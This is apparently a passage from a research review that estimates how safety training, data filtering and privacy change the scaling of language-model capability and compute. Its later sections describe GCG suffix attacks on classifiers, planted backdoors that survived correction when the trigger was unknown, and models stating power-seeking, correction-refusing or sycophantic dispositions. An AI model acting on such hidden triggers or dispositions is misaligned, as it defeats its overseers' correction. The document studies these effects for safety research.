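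The re-analysed Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much larger a model must be to make up for missing training text. Suppose a developer has just enough text for a compute-optimal run and permanently loses 8% of it. A model with 9% more parameters would make up the difference. Total training compute would hardly change, because the larger model trains on less text, but the model would take more compute to run. If the developer lost half the text, it would need 2.5 times as many parameters and 26% more training compute.

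Removing text has a different effect on a developer who has run out of text and keeps adding compute. With the amount of text fixed, loss approaches the floor plus the token term, so removing text raises the lowest loss that any model can reach. This is the higher-floor case, in which the penalty eventually becomes infinite. The rise is small for a large corpus. Losing 8% of 10 trillion tokens adds about 0.001 nats, and losing half adds about 0.01. Repeating text or generating synthetic text would reduce the rise further.

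An average over all text hides a shortage of text in a single subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter improved general knowledge because other articles replaced the ones it removed. But there were no other medicine or chemistry articles to add, and the slowdown in those subjects was threefold. Token filtering should help here because it keeps the harmless parts of a mixed document.

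### Training with privacy guarantees

Differential privacy also limits what a model learns, by restricting how much any single training example can affect it, usually by adding noise to the updates. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, fitted separate scaling laws because private training behaves very differently from ordinary training. Their laws relate compute, privacy and performance. A curve of loss against compute alone therefore describes only one choice of privacy settings, and an offset or exponent read from it applies only to those settings.

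*VaultGemma* (2025) builds on this work. Its scaling law uses the loss of each configuration at its estimated best learning rate, which reduces the risk that poor tuning distorts the curve. The resulting one-billion-parameter model scored 39% on HellaSwag and 11% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 61% and 40%. These gaps are large, but the two models are not a matched pair and represent only one size, so they don't show whether the performance lost to privacy grows with model size.

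### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, because anyone would be able to download it. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks in an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material.

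The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Measured in log-odds, the cuts removed about 27% of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made over K3.

The effect may have been modest partly because the cuts came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, places the removal in mid-training (a stage between pretraining and final tuning) and reinforcement learning. The model would have kept whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through pretraining.

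This is a rare comparison of models with and without a safety measure at close to frontier scale, but it provides only one data point in the forget domain. Moonshot kept general coding tasks in the training mix, but neither Baptista nor Maier reports a general coding score for the version without the cuts, so the effect on the retain domain is unknown. Converting the 9.5-point drop into a slowdown would require scores on the same test from unfiltered models trained with different amounts of compute.

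## Post-training and existing model families: does safety get cheaper with size?

Developers do much of their safety training after pretraining. Researchers can therefore study it on existing models of several sizes, which is far cheaper than pretraining a new series. They usually compare each model's benchmark scores before and after safety training. The common view that safety training hurts the performance of small models but not large ones rests mainly on two early comparisons of this kind.

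### The early results

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a very mild measure in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed a prompt before the user's text to make the model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, or trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there. On two sets of Python exercises, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the measure lowered scores slightly, and the effect did not depend significantly on model size.

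Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied a stronger measure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People choose between a model's answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to give the kind they prefer. After RLHF, small models scored much worse on average across seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and word prediction. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on zero-shot tests, which give no worked examples, and scored the same as before on few-shot tests, which give several. Canale puts the change from loss to gain at about 10 billion parameters.

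The difference between the zero-shot and few-shot results suggests that RLHF taught the large models nothing new about the subjects. Worked examples show a model without RLHF what sort of answer is wanted, and RLHF added nothing when the prompt included them. Bai and colleagues similarly explain why RLHF improved the programming scores of models already trained on code, "presumably by improving general-purpose instruction following". A developer could teach a model to follow instructions without harmlessness training, so the zero-shot gain probably overstates the benefit of that training.

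How much post-training lowers a model's performance depends on the method as well as the model's size. Canale's review of earlier work notes that RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests, and that mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RLHF greatly reduced the drop.

Later work has found that safety training can damage the skills developers now care most about. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, summarises several of these results. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training damaged reasoning more than other abilities in large reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such damage by blocking changes in directions that matter for general ability. Scores fell by less than 1% on most benchmarks, but by up to 2.67% in mathematics and coding. Mou and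 colleagues (2025) confined safety training to a small add-on and kept losses within about 1%, with the largest again in mathematics and coding. These studies show which skills suffer but provide little evidence about how the damage changes with model size. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a modern model above 10 billion parameters loses no ability through safety training.

### Modelling a cost that changes sign

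A power law with a positive factor is positive at every size, whatever its exponent, so no power law can describe a cost at 1 billion parameters and a gain at 13 billion. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the cost also fails, because a gain is a negative cost and negative numbers have no logarithm. A researcher who left out the sizes with gains could still fit a line, but it would predict a small cost at every larger size, even if many large models had improved.

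Two capability curves, one with the safety measure and one without, can describe such a change. The curves cross if the measure worsens the offset but improves the exponent, as in the earlier crossover example. In that case, neither the offset nor the exponent alone describes how the measure affects capability.

Canale recommends converting the change in capability into an amount of training compute and treating that as a signed quantity. The logarithm of the compute penalty, ln k, works well. It is positive for a cost, zero for no effect and negative for a gain. The simplest model is

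ln k = u + v·ln(N/N₀),

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ is a reference size, u is the cost at that size and v is its trend. The sign changes at N₀·e^(−u/v). Two reducible-loss curves with the same floor give exactly this form, with compute in place of N.

Suppose safety training multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 at 1 billion parameters and by 0.9 at 13 billion. A straight line through these two penalties on log-log axes reaches 1, where safety training makes no difference, at 7.7 billion parameters. If the penalty at the larger size were 0.8 instead, the crossing would be at 5.2 billion, and if it were 0.99, at 12 billion. An ordinary benchmark error could easily move it that far, so "about 10 billion" is a loose description of one family and not a threshold for others. The line also predicts a penalty of 0.38 at a trillion parameters, a 62% saving in compute, which is hard to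 believe. A curve that levels off would be more sensible, but fitting it requires estimating another parameter, and Bai's team had only two sizes on the side where safety training helped.

Researchers should also fit the model separately to each skill, because an average over benchmarks can hide a loss in one of them.

### "Lying Is Just a Phase"

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports a much sharper change of sign. Amin collected scores for 63 base models from 16 families; base models have had pretraining but no safety training. The paper mainly compares scores on HellaSwag, used as a measure of reasoning, with scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Across eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores correlated at −0.989. Among larger models from several families, the correlation was above +0.78. Amin calls the regime of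 negative correlation the alignment tax and estimates that it ends at about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia.

The correlation describes how two abilities change as pretraining gets larger. It is not a safety cost in the usual sense, since nobody applied a safety measure to these models.

Any score that rises steadily with model size will have a strong negative correlation with any score that falls steadily, so a correlation near −1 doesn't show that better reasoning makes a model less truthful. Amin's permutation test indicates that the ordering is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't distinguish a direct conflict between the abilities from two independent trends. A plausible alternative is that larger models have learned more of the misconceptions that people write down.

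The point where the sign changes is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, which extends past the largest Pythia model. Two of the eight models are well above 3.5 billion, and because the correlation over the whole series is −0.989, any reversal between those two can only be slight.

Amin then divides each score by the model's width (the length of its internal vectors) relative to that of the smallest model. The Pythia correlation changes from −0.989 to +0.963, and the correlations in four other families also change from negative to positive. Amin takes this as evidence that the conflict comes from squeezing several abilities through a narrow output layer, but warns that dividing two bounded scores by the same growing number can create a positive correlation.

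An example with invented scores shows how strong that effect is. If the eight Pythia models' HellaSwag scores rose in equal steps from 30% to 65% while their TruthfulQA scores fell in equal steps from 25% to 21.5%, the correlation would be exactly −1. The models' widths grow tenfold, from 512 to 5,120, so dividing by width makes both scores fall steeply, and the correlation becomes +0.99. Setting TruthfulQA to 23% for every model also gives +0.99. The division would therefore produce the flip whether the two abilities conflicted, cooperated or were unrelated.

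Amin also offers evidence that doesn't use ratios. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a measure of similarity between the internal representations of reasoning and truthfulness fell from 0.725 to 0.639 at the output layer. A wider output layer raised it to 0.805. But in the 410-million-parameter model, which is also in the supposed tax regime, the ordinary output layer increased the similarity. A narrow output layer might therefore help explain the 1-billion-parameter model's result, but it doesn't explain the trend across the family. A better test would compare models with equal parameter counts and different widths, trained on the same text.

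The more useful finding is that the Phi and Qwen3 families, which Amin describes as trained on curated data, showed no negative relation at any size tested. Amin accepts that other changes in training could be responsible, but even then the trend would depend on how models are trained, so it is not a general law about size.

### The effort needed for a fixed level of safety

Benchmark comparisons usually apply one safety procedure and accept whatever level of safety results. Canale instead fixes the level and asks how much effort each model needs to reach it. The effort, or burden, is modelled as

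B = a·N^η,

where a is its size at one unit of N and η is the burden exponent. (Canale writes the exponent as α, which here already stands for the loss exponent.) Each risk and each training method has its own a and η.

The burden matters as a share of the developer's budget. If the burden grows as N^η and the budget as N^β, that share changes as N^(η−β), so it falls when η is below β, stays constant when the two are equal and rises when η is above β. When a developer trains every model on the same amount of text, compute grows as N, so β is 1 and a burden exponent of 1.2 means that safety takes a growing share. When the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, as the Chinchilla study recommended, compute grows roughly as N², and the same exponent means that safety takes a shrinking share.

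Different risks can have different exponents, and if their burdens add up, the risk with the largest exponent eventually dominates the total. Even a precise average over risks would then be misleading.

### Adversarial training of classifiers

The best public data on effort come from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. They then used an attack called GCG to search for ten tokens that, when added to the end of a text, would make the classifier give the wrong answer. In adversarial training, they repeatedly attacked a model and trained it on the attacked texts with their correct labels.

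Size alone didn't reliably protect the models. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, the attack worked better against a model of 6.7 billion parameters than against one of 124 million. Adversarial training helped at every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they needed more in total.

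Canale preregistered a method for estimating a burden exponent, then applied it to these data. The main analysis covers eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two runs at each. The burden is the compute used until the attack succeeds on at most 10% of spam texts. The success rate must still be at or below 10% at the next check, and accuracy on ordinary texts must stay within two points of its starting value.

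The estimated exponent was 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. These models all had the same amount of pretraining text, so the threshold is 1. The exponent is below that, so as models grew, the defence's compute fell relative to pretraining compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Three other classification tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49, although the interval for one was too wide to draw a conclusion.

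The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attack got stronger during each run. Small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which may have inflated their costs and made the exponent too low. The estimate for the four smallest sizes, which all trained for the same number of rounds, was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. The distortion would have to overstate the smallest model's cost about sixfold relative to the largest model's to raise the main estimate to 0.9, the edge of Canale's margin for keeping pace. A distortion that large seems unlikely, but the experiment can't rule it out.

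The exponent also assumes an attacker of fixed strength. Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size, an attacker could cancel a doubling of the defender's compute by less than doubling their own. If the attack compute needed grew as the square root of the defence compute, an attacker with ten times the compute would force the defender to use 100 times as much. The balance moved towards the defender as models grew. The team suggests that defence might eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues, but it had not gone that far in any model they studied.

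The defence worked poorly against unfamiliar attacks. Larger models stayed fairly robust when the attacker moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. Canale found that when the team trained with random tokens instead of GCG, no model reached the 10% target against GCG, so that method has no measurable exponent.

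### Correcting Qwen models

Because classifiers are very different from assistants, Canale ran a pilot on seven Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe at every size. In each run, Canale added a small trainable component to the frozen model and counted the training examples needed to reach a target while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within two points of its starting value.

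The target for truthfulness was at most 10% false answers on TruthfulQA. For stated dispositions, such as wanting power or refusing correction, the target was at most 5% risky answers. For sycophancy, it was agreeing with a user's stated opinion at most 55% of the time, where 50% is neutral. Another test used five instruction-tuned models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers.

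The exponents below are for the burden measured in compute. Processing an example takes compute in proportion to model size, so the exponent for the number of examples is lower by 1. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several tests at once.

| Behaviour corrected | Exponent over all sizes | Interval | Exponent from 7 billion parameters up |
|---|---|---|---|
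| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy, as registered | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Sycophancy, with two more runs at 72 billion | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Backdoor with a known trigger (up to 14 billion) | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Not reported |

By the registered rule, correcting false answers and risky dispositions takes relatively less effort as models grow, and the other results are undetermined. The last column is less encouraging, because much of the advantage comes from the smallest models and the local slopes rise with size, as Canale proves they must when a burden is a sum of different power laws. At 72 billion parameters, the fitted curves have local exponents of about 1.15 for truthfulness and 0.99 for dispositions, both with wide intervals, so the relative effort may be roughly constant at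 that size.

The truthfulness result depends heavily on the choice of target. Before any correction, the rate of false answers fell from 53% to 12% as the models grew, so the largest model started almost at its target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (measured on the same basis) to 0.57, with an interval reaching 1. The evidence that larger models were easier to correct is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they had less to correct. The result for dispositions doesn't have this problem, because the starting rate hardly changed with size and the exponent stayed near 0.48 under this target.

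Sycophancy had the opposite pattern. Agreement with the user's opinion rose from 61% to 96% as models grew, but two of the three runs at 72 billion parameters needed only 128 to 256 examples to correct it. The third needed 2,048 to 4,096. A behaviour can become much more common with size and still take few examples to correct. A single run at the largest size can also badly distort an exponent.

A replication on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters again classified truthfulness and dispositions as getting cheaper with size. The disposition result depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general knowledge during correction to meet the target. Without that model, the disposition exponent was 0.85, with an ordinary 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

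Hidden behaviour was harder to remove. At every model size, 128 to 256 examples were enough when the developer knew the backdoor's trigger, but without that knowledge the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Most of these runs never reached the target, so an exponent can't describe how the number of examples needed changes with model size. The set-up may exaggerate the difficulty, because Canale kept the backdoor in a frozen component that safety training could counteract but not edit.

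All of these corrections took very little compute. If an example has 100 tokens, 256 examples contain about 26,000, compared with the 18 trillion tokens on which Qwen2.5 trained. The correction would then use roughly a billionth of the pretraining compute. Even with a burden exponent of 1.5, model size would have to grow many trillionfold for that share to reach 1%. Other parts of the process probably take far more resources. Canale didn't count the work of finding the failures, and testing took 45% to 71% of the processor time for models of 3 billion parameters or more. The pilot also scored only two-choice questions, so some of the training may have taught the format instead of a general change in behaviour.

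### From a burden exponent to a compute penalty

Loss exponents and burden exponents measure different things, and a high burden exponent is bad for the developer while a high loss exponent is good. Comparing the burden exponent of 0.60 for adversarial training with a loss exponent of 0.15 would therefore be meaningless.

The two can be connected when the burden is compute and the safety training leaves capability unchanged. A developer who spends C on pretraining and B on safety has a compute penalty of

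k = 1 + B/C.

If C scales as N^β, then k − 1 scales as C^(η/β − 1). The penalty k is therefore constant when η equals β, as with a pure offset, and shrinks towards 1 when η is below β. In the Pythia experiment, k fell from about 1.003 to 1.0003, ignoring any small loss of accuracy.

With η above β, safety eventually takes most of the compute. If α is the exponent of reducible loss in pretraining compute, the exponent in total compute approaches αβ/η. For example, with β = 1 and η = 1.2, a loss exponent of 0.15 would fall to 0.125. But the factor a matters as much as the exponent, and this limit can be very distant. With these exponents, if safety takes 1% of compute at 1 billion parameters, it takes only 4% at a trillion, and the developer's scaling curve would look almost unchanged.

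If safety training also reduces capability, the developer needs a larger pretraining run to compensate, and the two penalties multiply. A capability penalty of 1.3 and a safety budget equal to 4% of pretraining give a total of about 1.35 (1.3 × 1.04). To convert counts of failures or hours of human work into a cost, someone also has to estimate what each correction costs and how that changes with model size.

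The conversion doesn't generally work in the other direction, because two capability curves show one procedure's effect on capability whether or not it keeps large models as safe as small ones. It does work when researchers adjust the procedure to reach the same safety level at every size. The gap between the capability curves is then itself a burden, measured in lost capability.

### A geometric explanation

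Young tries to explain why making a model safer would reduce its capabilities, and why the reduction might change with model size. Young assumes that a model represents safety and each capability as directions in its internal space, and that safety training shifts the model a limited distance in that space. If the safety direction is at right angles to a capability's direction, training can make the model safer without changing that capability. Otherwise, the shift changes the capability too.

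For one capability, the tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. For several capabilities, it is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space they span. Young divides this into a permanent part, τ₀, and a part caused by crowding:

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d.

Here d is the model's width and m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because the model has too few dimensions to keep everything separate. With 100 such capabilities, the crowding part is 0.10 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at 10,000. It doesn't shrink if the number of these capabilities grows as fast as the width. The permanent part comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation.

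This could explain a cost that falls with size and then levels off, and the constant cost on Lambada could reflect a permanent overlap. It doesn't explain the change from cost to gain, because the tax rate is a squared quantity and can't be negative.

Squaring also removes the sign, which shows whether improving safety lowers or raises capability. When the safety and capability directions coincide, Young's equations make the two improve together by equal amounts, yet the tax rate is 1, which Young interprets as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of capability. This is true only when the directions are opposite. Young separately describes a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety, but the scaling law doesn't predict when a model would move from one case to the other. Accidental overlaps should help about as often as they hurt, so crowding alone doesn't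 explain why RLHF lowered small models' average scores.

The other measurements barely test the theory. Dividing by width itself produces the flip in Amin's results, so the flip is not evidence for an effect of width. Adversarial training is outside the theory's scope, because Young considers average inputs, not the worst ones an attacker can find. In Canale's pilot, only the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost much general knowledge during correction. That fits a loss that shrinks with width, but many other explanations fit equally well.

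Young proposes testing the theory by measuring the angles before safety training and checking whether they predict which skills suffer. The theory also predicts that the overlap falls with width for arithmetic and translation but levels off for persuasive writing and chemistry. Mathematics would be the most informative case. Young puts arithmetic among the skills whose losses should disappear as models widen, but explains the damage to reasoning by saying that reasoning and safety judgments share machinery. If they do, wider models should keep losing some mathematical ability. Applying the same safety training to reasoning models of different widths, and measuring mathematics in each, would show whether that loss shrinks.

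## From small experiments to frontier models: the risk in extrapolation

Guide Labs' sweep of interpretable models stopped at about 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, while frontier developers now train at around 10^26, about 5.5 orders of magnitude higher. A forecast over that distance can fail because the fitted slopes are slightly off, because the true curve bends somewhere beyond the data, or because developers have changed how they train models since the experiment. Adding more small runs mainly helps with the first problem.

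### Small errors over long distances

If the estimated difference between two exponents is wrong by e, the estimated compute penalty is wrong by a factor of roughly

10^(d·e/α),

where d is the number of decades between the experiments and the planned run. The table uses a raw-loss exponent of 0.06, the value Guide Labs fitted to its ordinary autoregressive models.

| Error in the exponent difference | After 1 decade | After 3 decades | After 5.5 decades |
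|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 0.004 | 1.17 | 1.58 | 2.3 |
| 0.0095 | 1.44 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

The bottom row uses the 95% half-width from the four-budget experiment described earlier. The standard error in that experiment was 0.0034, so an error of 0.004 is ordinary. An error that size would leave a developer who measured a penalty of 1.4 on small models unsure whether to expect 0.6 or 3.3 at 10^26 FLOPs. This factor of 2.3 in either direction equals about six months of progress if effective compute grows 5-fold a year, and three months if it grows 30-fold.

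These figures are slightly optimistic, because the distance is measured from the largest run. The data constrain the curves best at the middle of the sweep, which for Guide Labs is another three-quarters of an order of magnitude lower. Measuring from there raises the factor from 2.3 to 2.6.

The target compute is also uncertain. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, quotes a remark from Kaplan's article that many of Anthropic's 2026 models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, and reports that the count includes reinforcement learning. Another user replies that Kaplan's figure covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more. But when the exponent difference is off by 0.004, misjudging the target by a factor of ten changes the penalty by only 17%, so estimating the slope deserves more effort than estimating the target.

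### When the curve bends

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that change slope. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f).

Here y is the measure of performance, x is the quantity being scaled and a is the limit that y approaches. When y − a is plotted against x on log-log axes, the slope is −c₀ well before the break at d and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The larger f is, the more gradual the change in slope.

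The team fitted this formula and four simpler ones to the smaller-scale results on a set of benchmarks, then checked the predictions against the larger-scale results. The broken curve predicted best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. None of the simpler formulas was best on more than 14% of either group of tasks.

For language-model loss, though, adding a break improved accuracy only slightly. On a model with about a billion parameters, a power law without a floor was off by 1.7%, one with a floor by 0.17%, and the broken curve by 0.10%. The break helped more on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, where the power law with a floor missed the error rate by 4% to 14% and the broken curve by at most 1.3%. So breaks pose less risk to a developer who measures a safety cost in loss than to one who measures it in benchmark errors.

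Even a scaling formula that allows for a break rarely helps until the data extend past the break. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs for each amount of training data. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. In most of the team's other tests, the fitted points also already covered the break. A formula with one break has six parameters, so results from four compute budgets can't determine it.

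Suppose two raw-loss curves coincide, with an exponent of 0.06, until a sharp break at 10^22 FLOPs, where the exponent for the constrained model falls to 0.05. Experiments below 3 × 10^20 FLOPs would show no penalty, however many seeds the researchers used. At 10^26 FLOPs, the compute penalty would be a factor of 10^(4 × 0.2), or about 6.3.

That example is invented, but recent work on individual tokens makes something like it conceivable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on single tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stays flat, drops over a short stretch of training and then flattens again. Many of these drops come early and progressively fewer come later, and their sum closely reproduces the smooth curve of total loss. A safety measure that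 interfered only with tokens learned late would therefore barely change the loss in short training runs.

Researchers can also change the total curve on purpose. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens were about to be learned, validation loss fell 11% faster. A safety measure that removes or reweights text might slow that fall in the same way, though the team didn't test this.

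### A burden that steepens

Canale proves that when a safety burden is a sum of power laws with positive factors, a straight line fitted on log-log axes underestimates the burden of every larger model. The local exponent (the slope at a given size) is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each part's share of the total. The fastest-growing part makes up more of the total as models grow, so the average rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. It stays constant only if the exponents are all the same.

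Suppose the smallest model in a series needs 100 units of safety work. An easy problem accounts for 95 of them and grows as the square root of model size, while a hard one accounts for 5 and grows as size to the power 1.2. With n as size relative to the smallest model,

B = 95·n^0.5 + 5·n^1.2.

A researcher measures the burden without error at five evenly spaced sizes from n = 1 to n = 100 and fits a line.

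| Relative size, n | True burden | Fitted line | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 91 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 380 | 422 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2,206 | 1,967 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 22,910 | 9,160 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 325,000 | 42,700 | 1.18 |

The fitted exponent is 0.67, and the line explains 99.3% of the variation. If the budget grows in proportion to n, safety's share of it starts to rise at about n = 250, but the researcher would conclude from the fit that the share keeps shrinking. By n = 10,000, the burden is 7.6 times the forecast.

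The slopes between neighbouring sizes are some warning, since they rise from 0.55 to 0.61, 0.70 and 0.83, so Canale wants the last slope reported beside the overall fit. Extending that slope to n = 10,000 gives a burden of about 100,000, which is closer than the fitted line's estimate but still less than a third of the true value.

The cost of safety work can stay small even when the forecast is badly wrong. If safety work took 1% of the budget at the smallest size, it would take 0.22% at n = 100 and 0.32% at n = 10,000. The developer would have expected 0.04% at n = 10,000, but could still easily afford the difference.

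Failures that nobody detects make the underestimate worse if they grow faster than the detected ones. In Canale's toy model, whose exponents are invented, a fit to detected failures in small models gives an exponent 0.39 below the one that all failures eventually follow. Curvature accounts for 0.24 of that shortfall and undetected failures for 0.15.

The same mathematics applies to reducible loss, except that the slowest-falling part dominates at large scale. A safety measure might add a small component to the loss that falls more slowly than the rest. Its effect would then look almost like a pure offset in small runs and like a worse exponent in large ones. A higher floor is the extreme case, in which the added component doesn't fall at all.

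### An overhead that fades

Canale notes that curves fitted to small models can instead overestimate a burden if part of it levels off or disappears at scale. This would happen, for example, if part of the burden came from working through a list of known failure types that developers eventually finish.

A fixed overhead in the model can make extrapolations too high or too low. Suppose an interpretability module adds as much arithmetic per token as 50 million extra parameters, and has no other effect. The compute penalty is 1.5 for a network of 100 million parameters, 1.17 for one of 300 million and 1.05 for one of a billion. Averaging these and treating the result as constant would give a penalty of 1.24 at 100 billion parameters, where the true figure is 1.0005. Fitting a line to the logarithm of the penalty would give 0.50, which would mean that the module halves the compute needed, although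 it can only add to it.

The right curve here is k = 1 + H/N, where N is the network's size and H is the module's equivalent size, and it holds only while H stays fixed. Three data points would not be enough to identify this curve, but a researcher who knows where the overhead comes from can write it down before training anything.

### When the recipe changes

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If so, small experiments and frontier models may differ less in compute than outsiders thought, but they differ more in methods. Few developers will keep the same training recipe while scaling up by 5.5 orders of magnitude, so a penalty measured today has to hold across several changes of recipe to be useful.

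Whether it does depends on how well the safety measure combines with each new method. Let a new method cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor g without the measure and g′ with it. The penalty then changes from k to

k_new = k·g/g′.

It carries over unchanged only if the method helps both models equally.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many parts for each token, are a useful test case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of their advantage over dense models, which use every part for every token. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOPs and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

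A safety measure might have a constant penalty of 1.38 on dense models. If it combines perfectly with a mixture of experts, the penalty is still 1.38. If it allows only half of a 7-fold gain, the penalty is 2.8, and if the two can't be combined at all, it is 9.7. In the last case the penalty also grows with compute, because the advantage the developer gives up does too. These larger penalties would not be visible in the dense models' scaling curves, which could be perfectly parallel.

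The opposite can also happen. For example, better software for sparse matrices would reduce the penalty of weight-sparse transformers without helping dense ones much.

Some effects of a method barely appear at the scale of a typical experiment. According to estimates discussed by Forethought, algorithms improved training efficiency 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at the compute levels in use at the time, but only 155-fold at a fixed 10^18 FLOPs. The move from the LSTM to the transformer dominates both figures, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a typical change. Still, someone who experimented only at 10^18 FLOPs would have missed most of the gain, and could miss an efficiency loss in the same way.

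Forethought also cites a study of data filtering that is a more direct warning for safety work. It found that filtering training text for quality helps at low compute but hurts at high compute, where not filtering at all eventually works best. A filter that removes dangerous material has a different purpose, but it can also improve the average quality of a small model's training text. That benefit could disappear in a large run.

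Small sweeps also rarely run short of training text. The largest compute-optimal run in a sweep that ends at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs needs only about 30 billion tokens, so the sweep can't show how much filtering hurts performance once there is no more text to replace what was removed.

Reinforcement learning is harder to account for. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference was due to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss can't show whether a safety measure slows a model's learning during reinforcement learning.

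Suppose an unconstrained model's training compute is split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the constrained model must match its capability at the end of each stage. With a pretraining penalty of 1.38 and no effect on reinforcement learning, the total penalty is 1.19. If the measure also triples the compute needed for reinforcement learning, the total penalty is 2.19. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute, the pretraining curves become less informative about the total penalty.

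Training curves omit inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. A module that adds 10% to the arithmetic per token adds 10% to the computation for every answer, and reasoning models generate thousands of tokens per answer. A developer might also let a constrained model reason for longer to make up for lost ability. The training penalty would then look small because users would be paying for the extra computation at inference.

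Regime changes can be abrupt, as the break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests, whatever the doubts about that series.

### The record of developers' own forecasts

Developers could reply that they make such extrapolations routinely and with good results. OpenAI has said it built GPT-4 with training methods meant to behave predictably across scales. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" and notes that it can predict a model's strength after pretraining.

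Published results support this for loss under a fixed recipe. Li and colleagues used their thousand-model grid to predict the loss of a model with 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times the scale they had fitted, and their error was 0.47%. Their average error across all test points was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. That formula assumes that extra training data helps models of every size at the same rate, so it fits worse at the edges of the data than near the middle.

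Predictions were much more accurate when the fit included larger models. When Li and colleagues fitted models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, their prediction of a 6.4-billion-parameter model's loss was off by 0.6%. Including models of up to 5.4 billion parameters cut the error to 0.06%. The method also worked on a mixture of English and Chinese text, so it doesn't depend on one dataset.

Some evidence supports extrapolating over longer distances too. Caballero and colleagues report accurately extrapolating benchmark performance to scales more than 100,000 times larger than those they fitted, which is nearly the distance from a small sweep to a frontier model. However, the large-scale results already existed when they tested the extrapolation.

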